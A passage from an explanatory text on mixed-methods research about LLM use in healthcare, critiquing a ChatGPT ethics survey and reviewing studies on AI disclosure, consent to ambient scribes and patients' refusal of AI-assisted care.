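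Researchers can look instead for characteristics that divide people, and in Handler and colleagues' survey, previous use of AI divided respondents much more clearly than politics or insurance did. For the practice with the AI-drafted replies, a split this even would be a reason to let each patient decide whether the doctor may use drafts, because any single rule would go against the wishes of nearly half of them.

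## Combining the two kinds of evidence: a ChatGPT study examined

Surveys and interviews can make up for each other's weaknesses, but only if researchers integrate the results. This means comparing the numerical and verbal findings and drawing one conclusion from both.

### Three basic designs

*Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* distinguishes three basic designs by what researchers want from them.

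In a convergent design, researchers collect both kinds of data at about the same time, analyse them separately and see whether the results agree. The practice with the AI-drafted replies could send all its patients a questionnaire and interview twenty of them in the same month. This design is quick and popular. *A Methodological Review of Mixed Methods Research in Palliative and End-of-Life Care* found it in 57.9% of 159 studies. Its drawback is that researchers can't use what they learn in the interviews to improve the questionnaire, because patients have already filled it in.

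An explanatory sequential design starts with a survey and uses interviews to explain the results. If patients over 70 mind undisclosed drafts less than younger patients do, the researchers can ask some of the older patients why. This works only if the interviewees are people whose answers need explaining. *Investigation of Barriers and Facilitators to Medication Adherence in Patients*, a study of type 2 diabetes, drew its interviewees from people who had completed the survey. Researchers can also choose interviewees by their scores. *Mixed Methods Research on Family Caregiving for Stroke Survivors* describes a study in which Yousaf and colleagues used a survey to find the carers at highest risk and then interviewed them.

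An exploratory sequential design starts with interviews and uses them to write the survey. In *Using an exploratory sequential mixed methods design*, researchers adapted a questionnaire about illness for African Americans with diabetes by writing new items based on their qualitative data. This is probably the best design for studying norms about LLMs, because researchers can seldom predict which distinctions a group makes. But it is slow, and the software may change before the survey goes out.

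### Joint displays

A joint display is a table or figure that sets numerical results beside verbal ones. *Data missingness in the Michigan NEMSIS (MI-EMSIS) dataset*, a study of gaps in ambulance records, describes how to make one:

1. List the numerical findings in one column and the interview themes in another.
2. Rearrange both columns until related findings are side by side.
3. Add a third column and write in each row what the two findings mean together.

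Methodologists call the entries in the third column meta-inferences. *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods* sorts the ways the two findings can relate into confirmation, where the interviews support the numbers; expansion, where the two findings cover different aspects of the same thing; and discordance, where they conflict.

*Understanding neurocognitive recovery in older adults after total hip arthroplasty* displays test results beside patients' own accounts. One row covers executive functions, the mental abilities people use to plan and control what they do. Recovery was delayed in 12 of 40 patients on one test and 10 of 40 on another. In the next column, one patient describes propping himself in a corner so that he could work the coffee maker, and another admits that a crutch might end up in the wall when he couldn't get his trousers on. A nurse who saw only the test scores would not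 have known to ask about either problem.

*Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against treating a joint display as a check on whether the two columns agree, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose that most patients at the practice rate a notice about AI as very important, but none of those interviewed can remember whether their last message had one. This disagreement would be the most useful row in the table for the practice, since it suggests that a line at the bottom of the message is not enough.

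### The GRAMMS standard

Good Reporting of a Mixed Methods Study (GRAMMS) is a list of six things that researchers should include when they write up a mixed-method study. It dates from 2008. As Munce, Fàbregues and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the Good Reporting of a Mixed Methods Study (GRAMMS) Reporting Guidelines*, summarise it, researchers should:

1. justify using mixed methods for their question;
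2. describe the design, including the purpose, priority and order of the methods;
3. describe the sampling, data collection and analysis for each method;
4. explain where and how integration happened, and who took part in it;
5. describe any limitation of one method that comes from the presence of the other;
6. describe what they learned by combining the methods.

Researchers often neglect the last two items. *Use of mixed methods research in intervention studies* scored 34 studies of science education against an adapted version of the list. Thirty reported evidence of integration, but 25 described no insight gained from it, and none described a limitation that one method had imposed on the other. Such a limitation could arise if a patient who has just rated ten statements about "transparency" uses that word in her interview, when she would otherwise have said that she likes to know who she's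 talking to.

Munce and colleagues are preparing a new version, GRAMMS 2.0, partly because they think one item on integration is too few. They say integration has remained weak in health research for almost 20 years. GRAMMS also covers only what researchers report. A paper could satisfy all six items and still contain percentages that don't match its own tables, so this section works through one study in detail.

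### How Veisi and colleagues studied ChatGPT

In *AI Ethics and Social Norms*, Veisi, Englert and colleagues (2025) studied how users and experts judge ChatGPT's ethics and whether it respects the norms of different societies. They chose ChatGPT after 82% of 350 people in a social media poll said they used it for daily tasks. They reviewed earlier papers and derived six themes: bias, trustworthiness, security, toxicology (harmful content such as hate speech), social norms and ethical data.

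They then wrote 22 Likert items. Two users and two doctoral students found the first draft too complicated, and two professors asked for an example in every item. Five users who tried the final version said it was clear. Between November 2023 and February 2024, 111 people in Iran, Germany and the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least a week completed the survey. The researchers recruited them through Telegram, LinkedIn, X and Instagram. Three quarters had a master's degree and 97% were under 40.

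From March to August 2024, the researchers interviewed 38 experts from the same three countries for 30 to 45 minutes each, in English, German or Persian. They translated the interviews with DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT, had native speakers check the results, and did the thematic analysis in pairs, first separately and then together.

Veisi and colleagues say they held the interviews to understand the reasons behind the survey answers, so the design is explanatory sequential. But they interviewed a separate group of experts. A cybersecurity researcher can explain why people might distrust ChatGPT with their data, but not why a particular respondent ticked "disagree". The experts' fields ranged from AI and digital media to finance and chemistry, but none of them were clinicians, although the paper begins with the use of LLMs in healthcare.

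### What they found and concluded

The survey's most useful result for a hospital is that 69 of 109 respondents (63%) agreed that ChatGPT should have limits and specific boundaries. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points, but these respondents were volunteers from social media, so the real uncertainty is larger. The question gave the example of ChatGPT being "limited to responding" in the roles of doctor or psychologist. The researchers presumably meant that ChatGPT should hold back in those roles, but respondents could also have read it as saying that ChatGPT should play only those roles.

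Respondents were more divided on most other items. Of 110 respondents, 46 (42%) agreed that ChatGPT acts ethically, for instance by refusing an unethical request. Only 28 of 108 (26%) thought it keeps users' identity and data safe. But 83 of 109 (76%) rejected the idea that it should put nonhuman interests before human ones.

In the interviews, several experts said that ChatGPT reflects the American and European text it learned from and gives worse answers about other places. One said that LGBTQ+ people felt misunderstood when they turned to it for mental health support. Five wanted clearer explanations of how it arrives at its answers. Many held ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, responsible for what it produces, though some thought users shared the responsibility. Iranian experts also said that people in Iran could reach ChatGPT only through a virtual private network or a foreign phone number, a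 problem that a survey of Americans would not have revealed.

Veisi and colleagues conclude that the main ethical obstacles are biased data collection and a lack of transparency. They recommend human oversight, more openness about data and explanations that users can follow. They also argue that ethical principles must suit local conditions. Computer scientists usually want a model to answer the same question the same way each time, but Veisi and colleagues think this definition of consistency needs revising if people in different cultures should get different answers. These proposals are reasonable and many other researchers share them, but it is less clear how far the study supports them.

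### Comparing the percentages with the item counts

The appendix gives the number of people who chose each answer, so anyone can recalculate the percentages. Several in the main text turn out to be wrong or to describe the wrong people:

| Item, shortened | Agreed | Disagreed | What the main text reports | Whom the figure seems to describe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q5: Using ChatGPT can bring security risks | 35 of 110 (32%) | 58 (53%) | 52.7% acknowledged possible hazards | Those who disagreed |
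| Q6: Outsiders find it hard to understand how results arise | 14 of 109 (13%) | 71 (65%) | 65.1% thought results can't be explained to users | Those who disagreed |
| Q8: Hackers can target and use ChatGPT | 32 of 108 (30%) | 52 (48%) | 51.8% were concerned | Those who agreed or were neutral |
| Q15: ChatGPT can detect hate speech | 43 of 110 (39%) | 53 (48%) | 63.3% agreed | Those who wanted limits on ChatGPT, in Q12 |
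| Q16: ChatGPT may not write about hate speech | 44 of 109 (40%) | 28 (26%) | 33.9% had misgivings | Those who were neutral |

The errors in Q5 and Q6 are the most serious because they reverse the result. If we go by the printed wording, most respondents did not think ChatGPT brings security risks, and most did not think its workings are hard for an outsider to understand.

The appendix may simply have the wrong wording for Q6. The paper also lists the questions from which the researchers developed the survey, and one asks whether an outside observer can "easily understand" how ChatGPT's result was created. If respondents saw a statement worded that way, the main text is right and the appendix is wrong. Another item makes this more plausible. As printed, it says that companies should collect data ethically, for example by asking permission, yet only 35 of 109 people agreed and 32 disagreed.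 It seems unlikely that so many ChatGPT users oppose asking permission. They were probably judging whether OpenAI had collected its data ethically, which is what the original question asked.

This doesn't resolve the problem with Q5. The main text counts the 31.8% who agreed as worried and the 52.7% who disagreed as acknowledging the hazards, even though the two groups gave opposite answers.

Two other details suggest mistakes in handling the data. The researchers say they removed the one participant who had not answered everything, which should leave 111 answers to each item, but the counts for each item add up to between 98 and 110. The answers to an item about reliability (9, 32, 41, 25 and 1, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") are also almost the same as those to an unrelated item about the human factor (9, 32, 41, 26 and 1). This could be a coincidence, or somebody may have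 copied a row.

### What the Kruskal-Wallis test compared

To find out whether groups of respondents differed, Veisi and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which suits Likert data because it uses only the order of the answers. It ranks all respondents together from the lowest score to the highest, then checks whether some groups have higher ranks than others. Leaving aside a correction for ties, the statistic is

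H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × Σ(R_j² / n_j) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the number of respondents, n_j is the number in group *j* and R_j is the sum of that group's ranks. The more the groups' average ranks differ, the larger H becomes. With *k* groups, researchers compare H with a chi-squared distribution that has *k* − 1 degrees of freedom.

The researchers most likely grouped people by how they had answered a question about ethics, rather than by country. The results table gives four degrees of freedom, which means there were five groups, while grouping by country (Iran, Germany and the United States) would give two. A note under the table names the grouping variable as "Ethic". A Likert item has five possible answers, but none of the respondent characteristics the researchers report has five categories. They list three countries, three levels of education, four age bands, two sexes and two versions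 of ChatGPT. The table also leaves out one of the six themes, ethical data.

Dividing H by N − 1, which is 110 here, gives an effect size, the share of the variation in ranks that goes with group membership:

| Theme | H | p | H / (N − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 3.41 | 0.491 | 0.03 |
| Trustworthiness | 31.24 | below 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Security | 15.61 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Toxicology | 10.13 | 0.038 | 0.09 |
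| Social norms | 19.04 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

If the five groups did not differ, H would average 4 and the effect size about 0.04, so the figure for bias is what chance alone would produce. A Bonferroni correction for five tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.01. The result for toxicology would not remain significant at that threshold, but the other three would.

Veisi and colleagues conclude that the "sampled groups have different views" of how well ChatGPT fits ethical principles and social expectations. If the groups are what they appear to be, the test shows only that people who answered the ethics question differently also tended to answer the trust questions differently. This is unsurprising, particularly since one of the trust questions is whether ChatGPT's actions are ethically sound. The result doesn't show whether views differ by nationality, and readers can't make that comparison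 themselves because the paper doesn't report how many respondents came from each country.

### Which experts came from which country

All the evidence about national differences therefore comes from the interviews. The researchers report that Iranian experts mainly blamed bias on Western training data, while Americans and Germans pointed to racial and gender prejudice in society. They also report that, when discussing harmful content, Iranians tended to mention users who manipulate the model with clever prompts, while Americans and Germans were more concerned about misinformation and malicious behaviour.

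These contrasts depend on the speakers' country labels, some of which conflict. The paper quotes one expert, P3, as a participant from Germany and another, P19, as one from the United States, but its table of participants lists both under Iran. It cites P28 as Iranian, while the table lists her under Germany. The text counts 14 Iranians and 6 Germans, while the table has 15 and 5. Moving P3 to Germany in the table would make the totals match. The researchers asked about "country of study", so perhaps some people came from one country and studied in another, and the researchers were inconsistent about which country they used. This matters a good deal in a study of norms, because a norm belongs to a population, and an Iranian who has lived in Germany for ten years could belong to either population.

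Some of the quotations also don't fit the national contrasts. P5, an Iranian, gives the most detailed account of how to spread misinformation with ChatGPT, while P32, an American, describes getting round its safeguards by asking for fiction. Two Americans raised the dominance of Western viewpoints, supposedly an Iranian theme. The sample had only five Germans, so two or three remarks could create or remove a national difference.

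These checks concern the preprint. The final version of *AI Ethics and Social Norms* appeared on 16 October 2025 in *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. Its abstract (Veisi, Bahrami and colleagues, 2025) gives the same sample sizes, six themes and main conclusion, and mentions no corrections. An abstract wouldn't normally mention a relabelled participant or a corrected percentage, so anyone citing a figure from the study should first compare it with the item counts in the final version.

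### A joint display of what remains

The counts for items with clear wording are still usable as a description of these respondents, and the interviews are still a good source of concerns that a later survey could ask about. Veisi and colleagues discuss the two kinds of result theme by theme but don't set them side by side. A small joint display of their data might look like this, with experts' countries taken from the participant table:

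| Topic | Survey | Interviews | Meta-inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on ChatGPT | 69 of 109 (63%) wanted limits | "someone who knows prompt engineering can receive harmful content" (P8, Iran) | Expansion: many users want limits, and an expert doubts that the present ones hold. Neither result shows which limits people want. |
| Local norms | 31 of 98 agreed that local communities should be ChatGPT's role models, 31 disagreed and 36 were neutral | "We need AI that considers local cultures and contexts, not just Western viewpoints" (P19, Iran) | Discordance: some experts want local adaptation, but users are evenly split. |
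| Privacy | 28 of 108 (26%) thought ChatGPT protects users' data, and 47 (44%) disagreed | "since it collects users' data, there might be some concerns" (P38, US) | Confirmation: both groups include people with doubts, though the expert had noticed no actual problem. |
| Autonomy | 48 of 110 (44%) agreed that ChatGPT affects autonomy and freedom, and 39 (35%) disagreed | "It gives me more freedom, especially with writing" (P27, Germany); students "might become too dependent on it" (P19, Iran) | Expansion: the experts mention an effect in each direction, and the survey item doesn't separate them. |

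The row on local norms is the most interesting. One of the paper's main conclusions is that ethical principles must fit local conditions, but the survey respondents were no more likely to support this than oppose it. The disagreement might come from expertise, nationality or the item's example, which told respondents that a person in Iran should consider the laws and social norms there. An Iranian who uses ChatGPT to get around those laws would have a good reason to disagree. Veisi and colleagues could have asked their experts about this if they had made such a table before the interviews.

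The study measures hardly any social norms in Bicchieri's sense, despite its title and its citation of her. Most items are about what ChatGPT can do or how well it does it. Only a handful are about what ought to happen, and none are about what respondents believe other people do or expect.

### An Australian survey that hid the author

Veisi and colleagues asked about ChatGPT in general, but Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, gave 275 Australians two specific texts to judge. The respondents read part of an invented consultation in which a doctor and Camila, her grandmother's carer, discuss the grandmother's dementia and recent hospital stay. They then read two short summaries of it, one by a general practitioner and one by GPT-4 (a model several generations behind current ones), without being told which was which.

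| Question | Chose the AI's summary | Chose the doctor's summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which better captured the key issues? | 195 (71%) | 80 (29%) |
| Which felt more empathetic or patient-centred? | 170 (62%) | 105 (38%) |
| Which would you prefer to receive? | 195 (71%) | 80 (29%) |
| Which do you think AI wrote? | 148 (54%) | 127 (46%) |

On the last question, the margin of error is about 6 points, so respondents may have done no better than chance.

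Zhou and colleagues used a convergent design but integrated the two kinds of data more closely than Veisi and colleagues did, because each respondent explained each choice in their own words. Some liked the AI's summary for being "straight to the point", and others preferred the doctor's because it had more detail. On empathy, one respondent noticed that the doctor wrote that the grandmother "suffers from" dementia, while the AI wrote that she "has" it. Others said they identified the AI's text because it seemed emotionless or followed a template. But most respondents found the AI's text more empathetic, so seeming emotionless was a poor clue that a text was the AI's.

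The paper doesn't show how many people gave each reason. Software converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then sorted the answers into nine clusters per question. The researchers read and interpreted the clusters, but they don't report cluster sizes or describe anyone coding the answers by hand.

A more important limitation is that all 275 people judged the same pair of texts. Recruiting more respondents would give a more precise estimate of how people compare these two summaries, but would not show whether AI generally writes better ones than doctors. The doctor's summary is missing a word and spells Camila's name differently from the transcript. It also mentions her age and a video link, neither of which appears in the excerpt that the paper prints. Respondents might have preferred a tidier summary by a doctor. The AI's summary also always came first, as "Summary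 A", and some people may favour the first text they read.

Besides comparing the summaries, respondents rated Likert items. Of the respondents, 88% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them, and 91% said clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces. The items about summaries came after the comparison, so some respondents may have been thinking of the two texts they had just read. Researchers following GRAMMS should describe this kind of limitation. Half the sample could have been asked to rate the items before the comparison.

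Zhou and colleagues conclude that people judge AI by the quality of what it writes and by whether they can see a human in charge. The Likert items support the claim about human control well. The claim about quality needs more care, because respondents who don't know who wrote a text can judge little except its quality. When asked directly, 42% agreed that suspecting a summary was AI-generated would reduce their trust in it, and 25% disagreed. Zhou and colleagues report that respondents who correctly identified the AI's summary still mostly preferred it, but these respondents were guessing, and nobody had told them they were right.

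Respondents who chose the AI's summary were choosing the clearer text, so the 71% would not support a hospital's claim that patients don't need to know about AI drafts. The summary begins "Today, I met with Camila" because the researchers had told the model to write as a general practitioner, but they didn't ask respondents whether a doctor may send that sentence without having written it. To find out, they could show everyone the same summary, tell half of them beforehand that AI had drafted it and the rest only afterwards, and ask both groups whether the doctor should have said so.

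## What studies find about disclosure, consent and human review in healthcare

Most people say in polls that they want doctors to tell them when AI is used. In experiments, however, people tend to like a message less once they learn that AI wrote it.

### Which uses people want to hear about

The 72% of American adults who told Pew that disclosure is extremely or very important come from every part of the population. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important* gives figures from 62% of Asian adults to 76% of people aged 65 and over. A hospital can learn more from a question about particular tasks, which Pew put to half the sample, 1,737 people. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether a provider or their office "should tell you" if they use AI for each of six tasks:

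| Task | Should tell me | Need not tell me | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

A third of respondents didn't need to be told when AI is used for scheduling, so people weren't just agreeing with every item. The item closest to the case of the patient with the blood test is explaining lab results, and four in five respondents wanted to be told when AI is used for that.

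These answers are personal normative beliefs, not expectations about other patients. Pew also did not specify whether a doctor checks the AI's work or what counts as telling patients, which could mean a poster in the waiting room, a line under a message or a conversation. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, but a conversation about AI would take time from their appointment.

In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study of 18 radiologists, ten said that patients should be informed about the use of AI and able to consent. Five saw no need for disclosure if a radiologist reviews the result, since patients don't usually hear about other image-processing steps either. Pew's question can't show whether patients would accept that argument.

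Telling patients that AI was used may also do little to help them understand how. Kikuchi reports that among people who said a provider had used AI in their care, only 22% understood very or extremely well how it was used, while 32% understood this not too well or not at all.

### What happens when people are told

In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. They read invented exchanges between a patient and a clinician, one a week for three weeks. The researchers varied three things:

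- the topic, which was a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan;
- the author of the reply, which was either a team of doctors or GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, with minimal edits by doctors;
- the label, which named AI as the author, named a human or was missing.

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 versions. Some labels were false, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Respondents rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale:

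| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's text against the doctors' text | 0.30 higher | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| AI label against human label | 0.13 lower | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| AI label against no label | 0.09 lower | 0.01 to 0.17 |

The penalty for an AI label is small, with 78% of responses expressing satisfaction, compared with 81% for no label and 82% for a human label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the AI or a doctor wrote the reply, so we can add the effects of authorship and labeling. An honestly labeled AI reply should therefore score about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points above an honestly labeled doctor's reply. Respondents also felt more cared for by the AI's replies, by 0.43 points, perhaps because those replies were longer and more detailed.

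The penalty was no larger for the possible cancer than for the refill. This is surprising because in Pew's results, the share of people wanting disclosure rises with the seriousness of the task. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that in 2023 patients hadn't yet formed views about particular uses, or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. The three topics also differed only in what the patient had asked about. The AI's task was always to write a reply, while Pew's tasks range from booking to diagnosis.

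The respondents were volunteers, and four in five of those whose education was known had a degree. They judged messages to an imaginary patient. The label named AI as the author, so the penalty might be smaller for a message that a patient's own doctor had checked.

Other experiments have found the same two effects. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 medical questions from the forum Reddit, with answers by physicians and by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 Americans read one answer, with a true or false statement of who wrote it, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5:

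| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The text of an answer mattered about three times as much as the label naming its author. But the physicians were answering strangers on a forum, and trained coders found their answers much more hurried than the chatbot's, so a doctor writing to a regular patient might do better. The researchers also excluded people who failed checks, such as being asked to recall the stated author. This left 978 people who had been told a physician wrote the answer and only 476 who had been told a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal in size, the chatbot label caused many more people to fail, and the remaining groups may not be comparable.

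*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* also found that the content of advice mattered more than its source. Participants found advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse rather than to AI, but whether it matched their intuitions had a larger effect.

Mentioning AI can also lower people's opinion of the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description, depending on the version, mentioned using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or didn't mention AI. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 with no mention of AI to 3.32 when it was used only for administration and about 3.15 for diagnosis or treatment, although the differences between the three uses were not significant. This supports the assumption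 behind the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, that a doctor who mentions AI while colleagues stay silent does worst. If every doctor had to mention it, patients couldn't avoid the notice by choosing a different doctor.

### Why people can want disclosure and mark it down

A patient can believe that doctors should disclose AI drafts and still be a little less satisfied with a message that includes such a disclosure. Pew asked people what doctors ought to do, while Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents how satisfied they were with a particular message. Lower satisfaction doesn't show that a person would rather not have known about the AI draft. Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked respondents directly whether they wanted disclosure.

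A small drop in the average rating could also come from a minority of patients. If 13 patients in 100 took one point off a message because it had an AI label and the other 87 ignored the label, the average would fall by 0.13 points. Most people could therefore want disclosure and still not mind learning that AI was used.

The Duke respondents rated unlabeled messages about as highly as those labeled as written by a human. Cavalier and colleagues think respondents may have assumed that a person wrote the unlabeled messages. This would be an empirical expectation, though the study didn't measure it. If they are right, a hospital that doesn't disclose AI use keeps its slightly higher ratings only because patients are mistaken about who wrote to them. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that health systems should disclose AI use, because patients have a right to relevant information about their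 care and the loss of satisfaction is small. The experiment supports the claim about satisfaction, but satisfaction scores can't prove or refute the ethical claim that patients have this right.

Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients may get used to AI replies. This could happen even if openness to medical AI in general has fallen since 2024, as one poll reported in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) found. The poll didn't cover messages, and people could become warier of medical AI overall while growing used to one form of it.

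### How to word the notice

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the Duke respondents ranked five possible notices. The most popular was also the shortest, though only 33% put it first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke is adopting it. The researchers had written all five notices to make patients comfortable as well as to inform them. The ranking shows which notice respondents liked, but it doesn't test whether they understood it, and a patient could take "automated tools" to mean a spellchecker.

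UC San Diego Health's notice attributes more of the writing to software. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, the notice says that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician. Members of the health system's AI governance committee had debated whether to have a notice at all, since doctors already use other shortcuts when they write. The wording tells patients that someone checked the message, but it is accurate only if the physician edited it. A hospital could choose between the two notices by showing each to a different group of patients and asking them who wrote the first draft.

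### Consent to an ambient scribe

Clinicians usually ask permission before using an ambient scribe. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied this consent process at NYU Langone Health in New York. They watched 18 clinicians use a scribe and interviewed them afterwards. Separately, 103 patients who said they had experienced a scribe completed an hour-long survey through a research app for $30.

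Three quarters of the patients (77 of 103) were comfortable with their physician using a scribe, but their consent depended heavily on what they were told. After a brief description of the technology, 84 (82%) consented. Only 57 (55%) did after a longer description that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The longer text added these details together, so we can't tell which of them put people off. The company's role is a likely reason, since 61 patients did not want the scribe's maker to have their data. In Nissenbaum's terms, many patients accepted the flow of information to the doctor but not to the vendor.

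Between 96% and 98% of patients said that how the clinic uses the recording, where it sends it and who can access it were important to their decision. Eighty patients wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. With a scribe present, 35% said they would hold back about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illicit activity. A scribe's note could therefore include everything said in the visit and still miss the patient's main problem.

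The answers about consent reflect what people say they would do, but patients in clinics behave very differently. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report on Kaiser Permanente, a health system in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused an AI scribe across more than 2.5 million uses. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small pilot in palliative care in which patients agreed in all 21 cases where the doctors went ahead.

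The true share of unwilling patients is likely somewhere between the two figures. Kaiser's is probably too low because Kaiser informed patients through signs or a spoken explanation. A patient who overlooks a sign can't refuse, and one who notices it has to object in front of the person she has come to for help. As one physician in New York put it, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Survey respondents don't face that pressure, and some of those who declined would probably agree if a doctor they trusted asked them.

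### What fits into a visit

Many doctors don't have time to give patients the explanation they want. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024, after shadowing five of them and having the others demonstrate how they used a scribe. Fifteen described introducing the scribe and getting consent as a burden. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit, and couldn't fully answer patients' questions about who could access the data. Several clinicians in New York were also unsure who had access, so even a long explanation might not tell patients what they most want to know.

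Doctors also adapted the practice to the patient. Some in Toronto did not introduce the scribe at appointments they expected to be stressful. One recalled patients who agreed at first but later asked to turn it off, usually when they felt vulnerable. One clinician in New York noticed that asking for consent could make patients suspicious. These accounts come from doctors, and Huang and colleagues did not interview the patients.

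Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking for consent in two stages. The clinic would send information before the visit, perhaps through the patient portal, and the clinician would confirm the patient's agreement in the room. Patients could also agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. The two-stage process seems the most workable answer to the shortage of time, and it lets patients decline without facing the doctor. It would help less with patients who don't read portal messages.

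Patients disagree about how often clinics should ask for consent to use an AI scribe. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026), in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, surveyed people waiting at a fracture clinic in England. Of the 54 who answered, 24 wanted to give consent every time the clinic used a scribe, 12 at every visit, and six once for all future visits. The other 12 preferred no AI. The first two options are nearly the same for someone who has one consultation per visit, so 36 people can reasonably be counted as wanting repeated consent. Yet only 28 wanted to be told when a clinician was using a scribe, so at least eight asked for repeated consent without asking for the notification it requires. They may not have considered the two questions together, and an interviewer could have pointed out the conflict.

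Interviews suggest that the disagreement is partly about where patients' information goes and whether a system is still being tested. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some heart patients saw AI as just another computer system that needed no special consent, and others were content to agree once. Consent mattered more to participants when their information might go to third parties. A member of the public in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought that people should have a choice while hospitals are still testing a system, but not after it has proved itself. On this view, someone would have to decide when the evidence is good enough to stop asking for consent.

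### May a patient refuse?

Suppose a patient with a complicated illness learns that her doctor uses an LLM to suggest diagnoses and treatments, and asks the doctor not to. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue that her autonomy alone doesn't settle whether the doctor should comply. Patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies and what happens to their information, but it is less clear that they have a claim over how a doctor thinks.

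A bioinformatician in the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* objected to requiring patient consent. The bioinformatician argued that surgeons don't ask permission to use a particular type of suture, that a doctor on call at night may need to look something up, and that a patient who could forbid either might get worse care.

The comparison with a suture works best when the doctor uses an LLM like a reference book. It is weaker when the software sends the patient's record to an outside company or largely determines what the doctor recommends. Temsah and colleagues prefer a comparison with trainees. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in their operation, because this can affect the result and who is responsible for it. An LLM can contribute to a decision in a similar way, although it may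 run in the background of so many systems that nobody can say exactly where its contribution begins.

Temsah and colleagues then separate two requests that the patient might be making. She may want the doctor to stop doing something, such as giving her data to a vendor. This is a negative claim, and it can carry a lot of weight. Or she may want the hospital to provide something, such as extra staff to do by hand what the software does for everyone else. This is a positive claim on resources that other patients also need, and it is harder to justify. At the practice with the AI-drafted replies, refusals could have very different costs:

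| What the patient declines | What the practice would have to do |
| --- | --- |
| AI-drafted replies | The doctor writes to her unaided, perhaps a day or two later |
| The ambient scribe | The doctor types the notes and looks at her less |
| An LLM's suggestions about her diagnosis | The doctor reasons without them and may miss a possibility |
| An LLM inside the records system that every clinician uses | The practice may need a separate system for her |

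The practice could easily honour the first two refusals. The doctor should explain what the patient might lose by the third, and the practice may be unable to honour the fourth. Temsah and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to find out exactly what the patient objects to, tell her which uses they can avoid and what the consequences would be, and record what they agree. They also say that a patient who refuses must not be coerced or lose care she would otherwise receive.

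Patients who refuse the use of a model in their care may have good reason to doubt that it works for them, for example if its developers tested it on few people who share their ethnicity, language or condition. But refusing could leave them worse off if their doctors have come to depend on the software. Temsah and colleagues fear that people who opt out could receive second-class care, and call for studies of how these patients fare.

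The most serious practical difficulty is that a right to refuse AI is worth little without an acceptable alternative. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes this argument, as did a respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, who wrote that without an equally available option "it's not really a right that can be enacted". Other respondents worried that radiologists might lose the ability to read scans without AI, which would take away the choice even if no one had decided to remove it.

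Existing law does not clearly settle whether patients can refuse the use of AI in their care. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that British patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that professionals have traditionally decided how to analyse a sample. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* found that European patients' law contains no explicit right to refuse automated medical decisions.

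Few studies have measured how many patients would refuse the use of AI. At the fracture clinic, 12 of 54 patients preferred no AI scribe, but they may not have believed that doctors must comply. In Pew's survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% were comfortable with the say they had. "More say" could mean a veto, but it could equally mean a conversation with the provider or a box to tick on a form.

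### Who should oversee the systems

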